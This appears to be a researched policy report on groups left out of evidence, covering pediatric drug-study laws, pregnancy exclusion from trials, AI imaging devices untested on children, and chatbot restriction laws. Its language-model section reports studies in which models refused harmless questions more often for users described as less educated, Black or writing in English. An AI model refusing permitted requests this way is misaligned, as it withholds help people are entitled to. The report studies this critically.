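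The reward is also useless for old drugs that already have generic competitors, including many of the drugs children take most. The law set up a program at NIH for these drugs. Speaking at the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Aaron Pawlyk of NIH credited the program with 26 label updates and said 11 more were on the way. Its authorized budget has stayed at $25 million a year since 2002, and the American Academy of Pediatrics told the same meeting that this had paid only for early studies of dose and safety. The program cannot afford the large trials in children that are needed when researchers cannot extrapolate a drug's benefits from adults.

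### Requiring studies

The FDA tried to require pediatric studies in a 1998 regulation, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress gave it that authority in December 2003 with the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), which mandates the inclusion of children in research regardless of who funds it. A company must study its product in children when it seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking the drug. The law covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines. It does not cover medical devices, including those that use AI.

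The company first gives the FDA a plan for its pediatric studies, no later than the end of Phase II. The FDA can then waive the requirement, for example if the disease occurs mainly in adults or if there is already evidence that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in children. It can also defer the studies until after the drug is on sale for adults, and usually does. The label must include the results of the studies, whether positive, negative or inconclusive.

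PREA has two large gaps. First, the FDA can generally require studies only for the use that it is approving in adults, so it can't require studies in children of a drug for an adult disease, even if the drug might treat a different disease in children. Congress partly closed this gap for cancer in 2017. Companies must now study a new adult cancer drug in children if the drug acts on a molecule that drives a childhood cancer, even one in a different organ. In the first five years after this change took effect in 2020, companies planned 73 such studies. The FDA says it could have required only 14 of them under the old law.

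Second, orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, are otherwise exempt. Anjali Deshmukh, a pediatrician who spoke for the American Academy of Pediatrics at the FDA's 2025 meeting, said that 52 percent of the new drugs approved in 2024 had orphan status, and that half to three-quarters of rare diseases occur in children. Many companies voluntarily study these drugs in children. But she cited an FDA finding that up to 36 percent of drugs for rare diseases that affect children were approved without complete pediatric information, most often because data on the youngest age groups were missing. The FDA could end the exemption by regulation, which the academy has urged it to do.

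### What children gained

Between 1998 and 2024, companies changed drug labels 1,313 times to add information about children, and the academy put the total at more than 1,335 by September 2025. Of the 1,313 changes, 838 came from PREA alone, 261 from the BPCA reward alone and 132 from both, since a company can earn the reward for a study it had to do anyway. The rest came from the 1998 regulation and the NIH program. Dionna Green, who directs the FDA's pediatric office, concluded that the requirement was driving drug development for children "to a much greater extent" than the reward.

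The difference is large enough to support her, but a count of label changes is a crude measure. PREA applies automatically to hundreds of applications, while under the BPCA the FDA has to request each study and the company has to agree. The BPCA can also cover diseases and uses that PREA cannot, so its 261 changes may include many that a requirement would never have produced. The number of changes also overstates the number of drugs. The FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* explains that one product can account for several changes, for example when a company studies older children first and younger ones years later.

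A label change can also follow disappointing results. One recent change came after studies did not show that a diabetes drug improved children's blood sugar. Such a change is as useful as a new approval, because it gives doctors a reason to stop prescribing the drug for children.

The most quoted sign of progress is the American Academy of Pediatrics' estimate that off-label use fell from more than 80 percent of the drugs used in children to about 50 percent by 2017. The academy had campaigned for both laws, and it does not explain in its two-page summary how it arrived at either number. The first closely resembles the FDA's figure for approved drugs without pediatric information on their labels, but many of those drugs are for conditions that children rarely have. A decline is believable, given more than a thousand label changes, but its size is uncertain. Even by the academy's estimate,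 about half of the drugs used in children were still being used off-label 14 years after Congress passed PREA.

### Studies that arrive years late

*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how PREA works in practice. It covers all 552 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023, about a third of which had pediatric study requirements. It excludes drugs that companies later discontinued and tracks 338 required studies of 166 drugs to the end of 2024.

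By then, 222 of the studies had reached their original due dates. Companies had finished 24.3 percent of these on time and 55 percent in total. More than half had received extensions, averaging 2.9 years. Companies were due to complete 92 percent of the studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but completed an estimated 59.5 percent. They originally had an average of 5.6 years to complete each study, so the deadlines were not impossibly tight.

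The delays carried over to the labels. Of 117 drugs with studies due, 64 had any new pediatric information on the label. The time it took depended on what the studies had found:

| Label change | Drugs | Average time after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a wider range of ages | 12 | 3.8 years |
| First approval for children | 45 | 5.7 years |
| Warning that the drug had not proved safe or effective in children | 7 | 8.3 years |

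A child who was ten when one of the last seven drugs went on sale would typically have been an adult by the time the label carried the warning. Companies have a commercial reason to report good news quickly and delay bad news, because a new approval brings in customers and a warning drives them away. But seven drugs are weak evidence that companies do this, and there is a more innocent explanation. Finding out that a drug does not work takes a full efficacy study, and companies planned an average of 6.5 years for those, compared with 3.2 years for studies of how the body handles a dose. All three average delays leave out the 53 drugs whose labels still had nothing, so the true delays are longer.

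Pediatric research is difficult because few children have any given disease, researchers need participants across several age groups, and companies developing similar drugs compete for the same patients. Surprisingly, studies that included babies or toddlers were about as likely to be finished as those in older children. The kind of drug mattered more: companies had completed 64 percent of studies of drugs for infections but only 40 percent of studies of drugs for the nervous system.

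McGonigle and colleagues also suggest that families and doctors have little reason to accept a randomized trial, in which the child may get the comparison treatment, when the doctor can prescribe the drug. The same problem arises with dying adults who can get an experimental drug outside a trial. PREA makes it worse by letting most of the studies wait until the drug is on sale. The FDA has good reason to allow this, since withholding a useful drug from adults until the pediatric studies were finished would harm them. But once it approves the drug, it loses its strongest means of making the company finish the studies, and researchers can no longer recruit the families who would have joined a trial to get the drug.

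### Letters without fines

A second study, *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025), followed 137 required studies of drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. Sixty-five of them (47.4 percent) fell behind at some point. The FDA sent noncompliance letters for nine of the studies. Two of the nine were later completed, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. Deshmukh told the FDA's 2025 meeting that her team had examined the letters the agency published between 2015 and 2023 and found that nine companies had never answered.

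The FDA can send a letter only after a company misses its final deadline, and it may already have granted an extension, so the lack of a letter for 56 studies doesn't always mean the agency was unwilling to act. This limit is a weakness in the law, because the FDA tracks each study's progress and often knows years before the deadline that a study is in trouble.

The larger weakness was that a letter had few consequences. The FDA published it along with any reply. In theory, the agency could also treat the drug as misbranded and ask a court to let it seize the stock or stop sales, but this would have taken the drug away from adults who relied on it. The law barred the FDA from withdrawing a drug's approval or imposing fines over a missing pediatric study, although the agency could fine companies that neglected required studies in adults. Companies finish the adult studies on time more often.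 Fines may be part of the reason, but adult studies are also easier to run.

Congress changed this on February 3, 2026. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) explains that the FDA can now seek financial and criminal penalties if a company has shown "a lack of due diligence." The agency must first send a letter, allow 45 days for a reply and consider the company's reasons. It must also list any penalties in its reports to Congress. It is too early to measure the effect on studies that take five years or more. The process still begins only after a company misses a requirement, so the change may do little for studies that are visibly failing before their deadline.

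Karst, a lawyer who has written about these laws since 2000, also makes the case against them. Pediatric studies are expensive, and the requirement applies however little a drug earns, so it can make a modestly profitable drug commercially worthless. A company can escape the new penalties by taking the drug off the market, which leaves both adults and children without it. Because PREA does not cover generics, Karst says a company could also win approval for a generic copy of its own drug and then give up the original approval, though he knows of no company that has done this.

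His objection is serious for drugs with small markets, and it is the best argument for keeping the reward alongside the requirement. But it does not explain most of the delays. A company that cannot do a study can ask for a waiver or an extension, and the FDA grants about 70 percent of extension requests.

### Pregnancy and the COVID-19 vaccines

More than 3.5 million women give birth in the United States each year, and no federal law requires or rewards research on the drugs and vaccines they take while pregnant. Serota, Crooks and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules and interviewed 29 experts for *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research*. One expert summed up the position as "the company choice." The FDA published draft advice on including pregnant women in 2018 but had not finalized it by February 2025, and in late 2024 its regulations still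 listed them as a vulnerable group. The table compares this with the two policies for children.

| | Reward for pediatric studies | Required pediatric studies | Studies in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, once the FDA asks | The FDA | The company |
| What the company stands to gain or lose | Six more months of exclusivity | A public letter and, since 2026, possible penalties | Nothing under federal law |
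| Main gap | Drugs with low sales or generic competitors | Orphan drugs and diseases that only children have | Nearly everything |
| Label changes from this policy alone, 1998–2024 | 261 | 838 | None, as there is no such policy |

Without either policy, Pfizer and Moderna excluded pregnant women from their large COVID-19 vaccine trials, which began in July 2020 and enrolled more than 70,000 people in total. By the time the FDA reviewed the results that December, 36 participants had become pregnant, about half of them in the placebo groups. That was far too few to show whether the vaccines were safe in pregnancy.

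The FDA authorized both vaccines without barring pregnant women, many of whom were nurses and doctors eligible for the first doses. Shimabukuro and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that 35,691 people vaccinated in the first eleven weeks had reported being pregnant to the agency's phone-based monitoring system. So tens of thousands received the vaccines before any trial had tested them in pregnant women. The monitoring found no obvious sign of harm, but most of the pregnancies were still under way, and there was no unvaccinated group for a direct comparison.

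Most pregnant women, however, waited. The CDC at first told them they could choose to be vaccinated, and did not recommend it outright until August 2021. In late September it reported that only 31 percent were fully vaccinated and that 161 pregnant women had died of COVID-19, 22 of them in August. Serota and colleagues put uptake among pregnant women at 45 percent and attribute the low figure partly to their exclusion from early research. It is hard to establish how much the exclusion contributed, because rumors about fertility were widespread and young adults in general were slower to get vaccinated. But when a woman reasonably asked her doctor for trial results in pregnancy, the doctor had none to give her.

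The companies had good reasons to keep pregnant women out of the large trials in July 2020. No vaccine of this type had been approved, and the companies had not finished the animal studies of reproduction. At least one in ten known pregnancies ends in miscarriage, so some women in a trial would have miscarried after a dose by coincidence, and a scare over a few such cases might have delayed a vaccine that everyone needed. But these reasons do not explain why trials designed for pregnant women were not ready to start as soon as the animal results came in.

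Pfizer started a trial of its Covid-19 vaccine in pregnant women in February 2021. It planned to enroll about 4,000 women but enrolled roughly 350, because by then women could get the vaccine outside the trial and few wanted to risk getting a placebo. Pediatric trials have the same difficulty once a drug is on sale.

### Dolutegravir

The trouble with dolutegravir, an HIV drug, was a small amount of alarming data rather than the lack of data seen with the vaccines. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) was preparing to recommend dolutegravir as a standard first treatment worldwide. It suppresses the virus faster than efavirenz, the drug it was to replace, and it has fewer side effects and is less prone to resistance.

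Researchers in Botswana were recording birth defects at the country's large hospitals in a study called Tsepamo. In May 2018 they reported that four of 426 babies whose mothers had been taking the HIV drug dolutegravir when they conceived had neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain or spine. That was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.12 percent among babies whose mothers were on other HIV drugs. Regulators issued warnings within days. WHO advised that women who could become pregnant should take dolutegravir only with reliable contraception, and some countries kept nearly all women of childbearing age on efavirenz.

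The estimate fell as more babies were born:

| Report | Neural tube defects after dolutegravir at conception | Rate | Rate with other HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 of 426 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| 2019 | 5 of 1,683 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 2022 | 10 of 9,460 | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Between the first two reports, one new case occurred in 1,257 births, a rate of 0.08 percent. The first four cases had probably been a chance cluster. In July 2019 WHO recommended the drug for everyone, including women who were pregnant or might become pregnant.

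The warning was reasonable. Even allowing for chance, the 2018 data suggested a rate of neural tube defects of at least 0.37 percent, three times the usual rate. The neural tube closes within about four weeks of conception, before many women know that they are pregnant, so stopping the drug after a positive test would be too late. Efavirenz was an effective alternative. Regulators and companies had been slow to act on similar early reports about thalidomide.

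The harder question is whether it was right to restrict the drug rather than tell women about the risk. In July 2018, women with HIV from 18 African countries met in Kigali and objected to a blanket exclusion that treated them all as future mothers, including those who used contraception or did not want children. The physician Caitlin Dugdale and colleagues then used the alarming early estimate of the risk to calculate the effects of giving women in South Africa dolutegravir instead of efavirenz. Over five years, the switch would prevent about 13,700 deaths among women and lead to about 4,400 more deaths among children. People can disagree about how to weigh those numbers, but a policy based only on the children's deaths is not obviously the cautious one. The later data eliminate most of the 4,400 projected deaths among children, while the benefit to women remains.

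A mandate to include pregnant women in trials would not have settled this. Such trials usually enroll women in the second or third trimester, long after the neural tube has closed. Neural tube defects are also so rare that showing a drug doubles the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take more than 20,000 pregnancies in each group. Only a system that records births on a large scale, as Tsepamo did, can answer the question. Trials in pregnancy are still useful for other purposes, such as finding the right dose, which can change with a woman's blood volume and metabolism. A rule modeled on PREA would need to require both kinds of research.

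### Liability and the next guideline

Companies usually say they exclude pregnant women from trials because they fear lawsuits over injured children. Serota and colleagues report that in 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found little evidence to support this fear. The COVID-19 vaccines also suggest that liability is not the whole explanation. Their makers excluded pregnant women from the early trials even though a federal emergency declaration protected the companies from most injury claims, including claims from trials.

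Lawsuits may be rare partly because few pregnant women have taken part in trials, so the committee's finding does not prove that the risk would stay low if trials enrolled thousands of them. Serota and colleagues therefore recommend a no-fault fund to compensate anyone injured in research. The existing federal fund for vaccine injuries covers only vaccines already in use. A no-fault fund would also be fairer to injured participants, who may now have to go to court.

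*Invisible in Evidence*, a commentary by Campbell and Hind, attributes the exclusion of pregnant women less to law than to a dislike of uncertainty, which makes leaving them out feel safer than it is. Campbell and Hind suggest that companies state, before approval, what evidence will be missing if pregnant women are excluded and who will bear the resulting risk. This would cost almost nothing, and a company might reconsider the exclusion if it had to write that patients and their doctors would bear the risk.

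The National Academies committee went further and recommended federal laws modeled on the BPCA and PREA. Judging by the results in children, a requirement would produce the most studies, and a reward could prompt studies of products that the requirement missed. But if Congress copied PREA as it stood before 2026, the studies would probably arrive years late. Congress would do better to set deadlines for the early steps that a company can complete before the product goes on sale, such as animal studies and a plan for recording births.

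For now, the main effort is international. In May 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline called E21, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025). It was open for public comment in Europe until that September. The European Medicines Agency has since published the comments, but *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21* reports that the final version is not expected until early 2028. The FDA issues ICH guidelines only as nonbinding guidance, so even then companies could still leave pregnant women out of trials.

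## AI systems that were never tested on the people they serve

An AI software company can leave a group out without anyone deciding to, just by using whatever data its partner hospitals have, whereas a drug company that leaves pregnant women out of a trial has to say so in its protocol.

Developers can overlook a group in three ways. Software that reads chest X-rays learns from thousands of past images, called the training data, which may include no children. The company then checks the software on new images, called the validation data, which may also include no children. Or the validation data may include children, but the company reports only an overall result. If the validation data covers 950 adults and 50 children, software that reads every adult's X-ray correctly and every child's incorrectly would be 95 percent accurate, and a hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason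 to suspect that the software fails on children.

Software trained without data from children is more likely to fail on them, but it may still work, because what it learned from adults may also be true of children. If it wasn't validated on children, nobody knows whether it works for them. If the company has validation data from children but hasn't reported them separately, it can easily find out with a subgroup analysis, although 50 children may be too few for a clear answer.

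### Counting the devices for children

The US FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device and keeps a public list of devices that use AI. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined all 952 entries on the list as of November 2024. Three-quarters were for radiology. Only 42 (4.4 percent) had labels that specifically covered ages between 0 and 17. Five distinct devices were exclusively for children, and the earliest of these reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device. The labels of 565 devices did not mention age.

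Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, had earlier found a share about four times as large, classifying 149 of 876 devices, or 17 percent, as labeled for children. Most of the difference comes from how the two teams counted devices with general labels, such as "patients of all ages." Zapotoczny and colleagues put 102 of these in a separate category. Adding them to the 42 gives 144 devices, or 15 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the later date of the second list and from judgments about individual labels.

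The count changes to 116 devices under the FDA device center's own definition of pediatric, which includes everyone under 22. But 74 of those devices are labeled only for people aged 18 and over.

The lower figure is more useful to a doctor. The 102 devices with general labels were more like the devices that did not mention age than the specifically pediatric ones, and none listed a registered clinical trial that would let someone check whether children took part. "All ages" may mean that the company tested the device on all ages, or only that it saw no reason to exclude anyone.

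Brewster and colleagues also looked for evidence of testing in the FDA's summaries of the 149 devices labeled for children:

| What the summary reports about validation | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The data included children | 28 | 19% |
| The data came only from adults | 22 | 15% |
| Not clear whether the data included children | 99 | 66% |

The 22 devices in the middle row are the most surprising, because their labels cover children but their makers reported testing them only on adults. The 99 summaries in the bottom row are harder to interpret. Four gave patients' ages in a form such as an average, which doesn't show whether any were children, and the other 95 gave no ages. Some of these companies may have tested their devices on many children without reporting it. Another 12 devices had children in their validation data but no pediatric label. The summaries cover only validation,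 and Zapotoczny and colleagues could not consistently find out what data the devices were trained on.

### Why nobody has to ask about children

The law that requires drug companies to study their products in children does not cover devices. Federal rules on drug labels address pediatric use, but the rules on device labels do not mention children or tell manufacturers how to state an age range. Device manufacturers also do not have to disclose whether their testing included children.

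About 97 percent of the AI devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, a process for products that are neither high-risk nor a new type. The maker compares its device with one already on sale. If the older device's label did not mention age, the maker has little reason to mention it on its own.

A company that does ask for a pediatric label may face a more demanding review. The FDA has no separate legal standard of evidence for children's devices, so reviewers decide case by case what evidence to request. Six of the 42 pediatric devices (14 percent) listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 7 percent of devices labeled for adults. The median review took 162 days for pediatric devices and 134 for other devices. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that reviewers expect more evidence when a label includes children. Six devices are too few to prove this, and companies report trials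 unevenly. But if they are right, extra caution on behalf of children discourages companies from making devices for them. A company whose label doesn't mention age avoids the additional questions, and doctors can still use its device on children.

Caution also limits the data on children. Doctors rightly try to spare them the radiation of X-rays and CT scans, so AI systems have fewer images to learn from. Many manufacturers may also put off testing in children for safety reasons. Those reasons are less convincing for software that reads images, because a company can test it on scans that hospitals have already taken for other purposes. This raises privacy questions, but it doesn't require any child to take a drug or have another scan.

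Zapotoczny and colleagues propose that when a company labels a device for all ages, the FDA should require or strongly encourage it to report results for children, or at least to justify leaving them out. This would be cheap for any company that already has the data.

### Whether software built for adults fails on children

Testing on children matters because software built for adults can do worse on them. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, gathered 20 studies that used adult-trained software on children's medical images without adapting it first. All but two found that it did worse on children. The table gives some of the results. "Overlap" measures how closely the software's outline of an organ matches an expert's, and 100 percent is a perfect match.

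| Task | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT, traditional software | 84% found | 68% found |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep-learning software | 96% found | 53% found |
| Outlining the lungs on X-rays | 95% overlap | 37% under age 2; 83% at 2–10; 94% at 11–17 |
| Outlining organs on CT | 80–92% overlap | 7–65% at ages 0–2 |
| Checking chest X-rays for eight problems | 97–99% accurate | 87.5% accurate |

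The same study tested both nodule programs. The deep-learning program was clearly better in adults but clearly worse in children, so a children's hospital that chose its software by the adult results would have bought the wrong one. The researchers attributed the program's weaker performance in children to nodule size, since the children's nodules averaged 5 millimeters across and the adults' 11.

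Age made the biggest difference. A baby's lungs have a different shape from an adult's, while a teenager's are much the same, and the software's performance followed that pattern. In the study of eight chest problems, 81.5 percent of the wrong results were for children aged two or under. When the researchers left out those children, along with one diagnosis (an enlarged heart), accuracy rose to 96.9 percent, about the same as in adults. These results are a good argument for an age limit on that product, and they are available only because the researchers tested it on small children.

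Many of the figures for adults came from earlier publications or the vendor, not from a direct comparison at the same hospital, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Several studies also reused the same children's images. The evidence for differences by age is stronger, because researchers found them by running the same software on children of different ages in one study.

Some hospitals use AI to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. In 2022, the American College of Radiology warned that software trained on adults could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their treatment. One commercial program detected only half the cases of collapsed lung in children under two. When researchers lowered the score at which it raised an alarm, it still detected only 60 percent.

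Adapting the software itself worked better. New models of children's lung shapes raised the overlap for children under two from 37 to 86 percent. Organ-outlining software trained on children's scans reached 78 to 97 percent at every age, and adding adult scans did not make it worse. But retraining requires access to the software's inner workings, which a hospital that has bought a commercial product usually lacks.

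### When adult data are enough

Celiac disease, in which gluten damages the lining of the gut, is a case where an AI model trained on adults also worked in children. Pathologists often diagnose the disease by examining a biopsy, a small piece of the gut, under a microscope. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, trained a model on biopsies from 8,421 adults at five British centers. They then tested it on 708 consecutive patients aged 1 to 17 at two other hospitals, 86 of whom had the disease.

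When the model compares a random patient who has celiac disease with one who doesn't, it gives the patient with the disease the higher score 98.8 percent of the time in children and 99.1 percent in adults. By this measure, it works almost as well in children as in adults. Jaeckle and colleagues think the signs of the disease in the tissue are similar enough at all ages for the model to recognize them. This fits the evidence from scans, where performance dropped most when what the software was looking for changed shape or size with age.

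The model looks less impressive when it has to give a yes or no. With a probability of 50 percent or more counted as a yes, it caught 89.3 percent of cases in adults and 80.2 percent in children, missing 17 of the 86 sick children. Parents would want to know about this gap, although with so few cases its true size could be much smaller or larger.

Jaeckle and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities instead, and leaving the doubtful cases to doctors. When they set aside the 104 children whose probability was between 10 and 65 percent, the model missed no child with celiac disease. But the published percentages imply that 29 of the 86 children with the disease were in the group set aside. The model's most confident predictions, which covered two-thirds of the children, were all correct, but only about 12 of those children had celiac disease. So the model seems good at clearing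 healthy children, but there is little evidence of how well it can confidently identify sick ones.

The children also came from different hospitals than the adults, so the study can't isolate the effect of age. It did not compare the model with pediatric pathologists on the same biopsies. Three of the researchers own shares in Lyzeum, a company the lead author is affiliated with.

Even so, Jaeckle and colleagues sensibly conclude that when few children's biopsies are available, researchers can train on adults' biopsies and save the children's for testing. If the test goes well, the gap in the training data did little harm, but if it goes badly, as it did for babies' lungs, researchers know they need to collect children's data for training too. A team that uses all its children's data for training has none left to check the result.

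### Testing an eye exam on young people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can often prevent blindness, but only 35 to 72 percent of young Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. An autonomous AI system might help. An operator photographs the back of the eye, and the software gives a diagnosis on the spot without a doctor looking at the picture. The FDA approved the first such system after a trial in adults.

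In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested a system of this kind that the FDA had not cleared for anyone aged 21 or under. Their trial, ACCESS, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a pediatric diabetes center. They randomly assigned 81 to an AI exam during a regular diabetes visit, and the other 83 to a referral to an eye doctor along with a scripted talk on why the exam mattered.

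Everyone in the AI group had the exam, but these patients were already in the clinic with the camera. In the other group, 18 of the 82 patients whom the researchers could count (22 percent) saw an eye doctor within six months. The trial mainly shows how many young people miss an exam when it takes a separate appointment, even after someone has explained why they need it.

The software found signs of disease in 25 of the 81 patients it checked, and 16 of those 25 (64 percent) then went to an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22 percent of the referral group who went, but the comparison overstates the AI's benefit because the 25 had just heard that something might be wrong with their eyes and the referral group had not.

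Many of the 25 were also probably healthy. A retina specialist who reviewed the images judged that the software had caught every case but had correctly cleared only 78.9 percent of healthy patients, which implies about 15 false alarms. An earlier study in young people found almost the same rate, 79.3 percent, but in the adult trial it was 91 percent. A false alarm sends a family on an unnecessary trip, which may be justified if screening finds the other ten patients, but the adult trial could not have predicted so many false alarms.

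ACCESS was small and did not follow patients long enough to show whether the exams saved anyone's sight, but it is still a good model for studying an excluded group. Young people used an uncleared system under supervision, with consent and a comparison group, and doctors now have some idea of what it gets right and wrong in patients that age.

### Language models and the way people ask

When Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote their paper, the FDA had not authorized any medical device based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People ask chatbots medical questions anyway. Companies and researchers often test these models, but mostly with clear, complete questions in standard English, and many users do not write that way.

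*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answer less accurately for some users. Each of about 1,800 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions was preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user. All three models answered the same misconception questions less accurately when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English. The drop was largest when both were true.

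Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. The models are also several generations old, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what happens today.

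More recent tests leave out the biography and change how the user writes. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that use a web browser to send emails, book stays or gather information. A separate model played the users, rewriting each of 74 tasks in the words of a particular person and answering the agent's questions. The agent never saw that person's profile.

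With the original instructions, the agents met 69 percent of the requirements on average. They met 50 percent when the simulated user was an expert in the field and 40 percent when the user was a retired person over 65 with a secondary education. Most of the drop therefore affects anyone who doesn't write instructions the way a benchmark does, and the older user loses about ten points more than the expert.

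In 11 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent was not at fault, because the user had asked it to stop before the final step and the scoring penalized the unfinished task. In about 60 percent, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got it wrong. Neither showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile nor requiring it to ask a question first made up the loss. A model simulated the users, and real 70-year-olds may write more clearly or less clearly than the simulated ones.

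In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) isolated the effect of fluency. They took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, had a model translate them into English at different skill levels, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but a poorly organized request tended to get a poorly organized answer. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's English, on a four-point scale, raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

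That is more than it sounds, because the effects of the aspects add up and using a model ten times as large raised quality by only about 0.21 points. The scores came from another AI model, whose ratings matched those of human judges only moderately well. The study also covers just the first answer, and a user can ask again. Zhou and colleagues reply that having to ask again is itself a burden that falls mostly on people who find writing English hard.

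In some languages the gap with English seems to have nearly closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, a 2026 paper on engineering questions, compared models' answers to the same questions in Persian and English. The differences ranged from 0.2 points in favor of Persian to 2.5 points in favor of English, and none was statistically significant. But exam questions are written to be precise, and Persian has far more written material for models to learn from than many languages do, so the result doesn't show how well a model would answer a hurried question in Zulu.

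### Neglect and misplaced protection

Most of these gaps come from neglect rather than from efforts to protect people. Developers overlooked Zulu speakers when building chatbots, and babies when training lung software on adults, because data were scarce, the market was small and no rule required anything better. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, reviewed AI policy in 135 countries and found the same pattern for language. Governments recognized the need for AI in local languages but did not require developers to provide it.

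As with the aspirin study that left women out to save money, there is no protective rule to lift, so someone has to pay for the missing tests or require them. Examples of neglect are also weak evidence against protective rules, because they show the harm of knowing too little about a group but don't show that protection caused that ignorance.

Refusals are different because they are often meant to prevent harm. Claude 3 Opus told one imaginary villager that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you," although it gave other users the right answer. Like the protectionist argument, this refusal treats a person's lack of education as a reason to withhold information, when a simpler explanation would have helped. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar effect in two small models, which refused more often when users said they were Black than when only their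 dialect suggested it.

Refusals of medical questions are now rare, at least in the models that *HealMed* (2026) tested in nine languages. The older GPT-4o declined 1.5 percent of questions in Swahili, 2 percent in Zulu, and none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06 percent overall, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, so a Zulu speaker could still get bad advice.

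A model can also be too cautious in one language and possibly not cautious enough in another. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused harmless prompts about different groups of people 169 times in English and never in Swahili. Swahili speakers got better service on these prompts. But the likely reason is that the model's safety training was mostly in English and taught it to react to particular English words. If so, a Swahili speaker who asks for something dangerous may also get an answer that an English speaker would not. Removing the needless refusals in English would not fix that, and the company would have to test the model's safeguards in Swahili to find out whether it happens.

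## Laws and company rules that keep groups away from AI

Chatbots that refuse to answer people who seem uneducated usually do so as a side effect of their training. Laws and company rules deliberately keep other people from using all or part of a chatbot. By August 2026, American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Such rules do several different things, though both supporters and opponents tend to call them bans.

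### Four kinds of restriction

| What the rule does | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bars a group from a product | Anthropic's 2025 terms of service | Nobody under 18 may use the Claude chatbot for anything |
| Removes features for a group | New York's S9051B, in force from January 1, 2027 | Chatbots must work without 12 listed features unless the company has determined that the user is an adult |
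| Forbids a use for everyone | Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Forbids the maker to exploit a weakness | Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act | AI systems may not exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm |

Anthropic's rule is a group gate because age alone determines who may use Claude, so a 15-year-old may not use it even for algebra. New York's law is, at least on paper, a feature restriction, which removes a harmful function of a product for a group and leaves the rest available.

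The line between these two depends on what counts as the product. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after a few weeks of shrinking daily time limits, but still let them make videos and stories with its characters. It had removed one feature of its app, but a teenager who used the app for companionship had lost the only part that mattered to them. The company said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions. Parents had also sued it over their children's deaths, and in January 2026 it and Google settled several of the lawsuits.

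The Illinois law applies to everyone, but it matters most to people who can't afford a human therapist. A licensed therapist there may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, to transcribe sessions, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. People in Illinois can therefore still talk to a general chatbot about their problems, and the law mainly affects companies that sell a chatbot as a therapist.

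The European rule prohibits certain uses of AI without barring any group from using it. To show a violation, a regulator must establish that a system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also have had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, in a way that caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. A chatbot that told confused 85-year-olds it would die unless they bought a subscription would probably violate the rule. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

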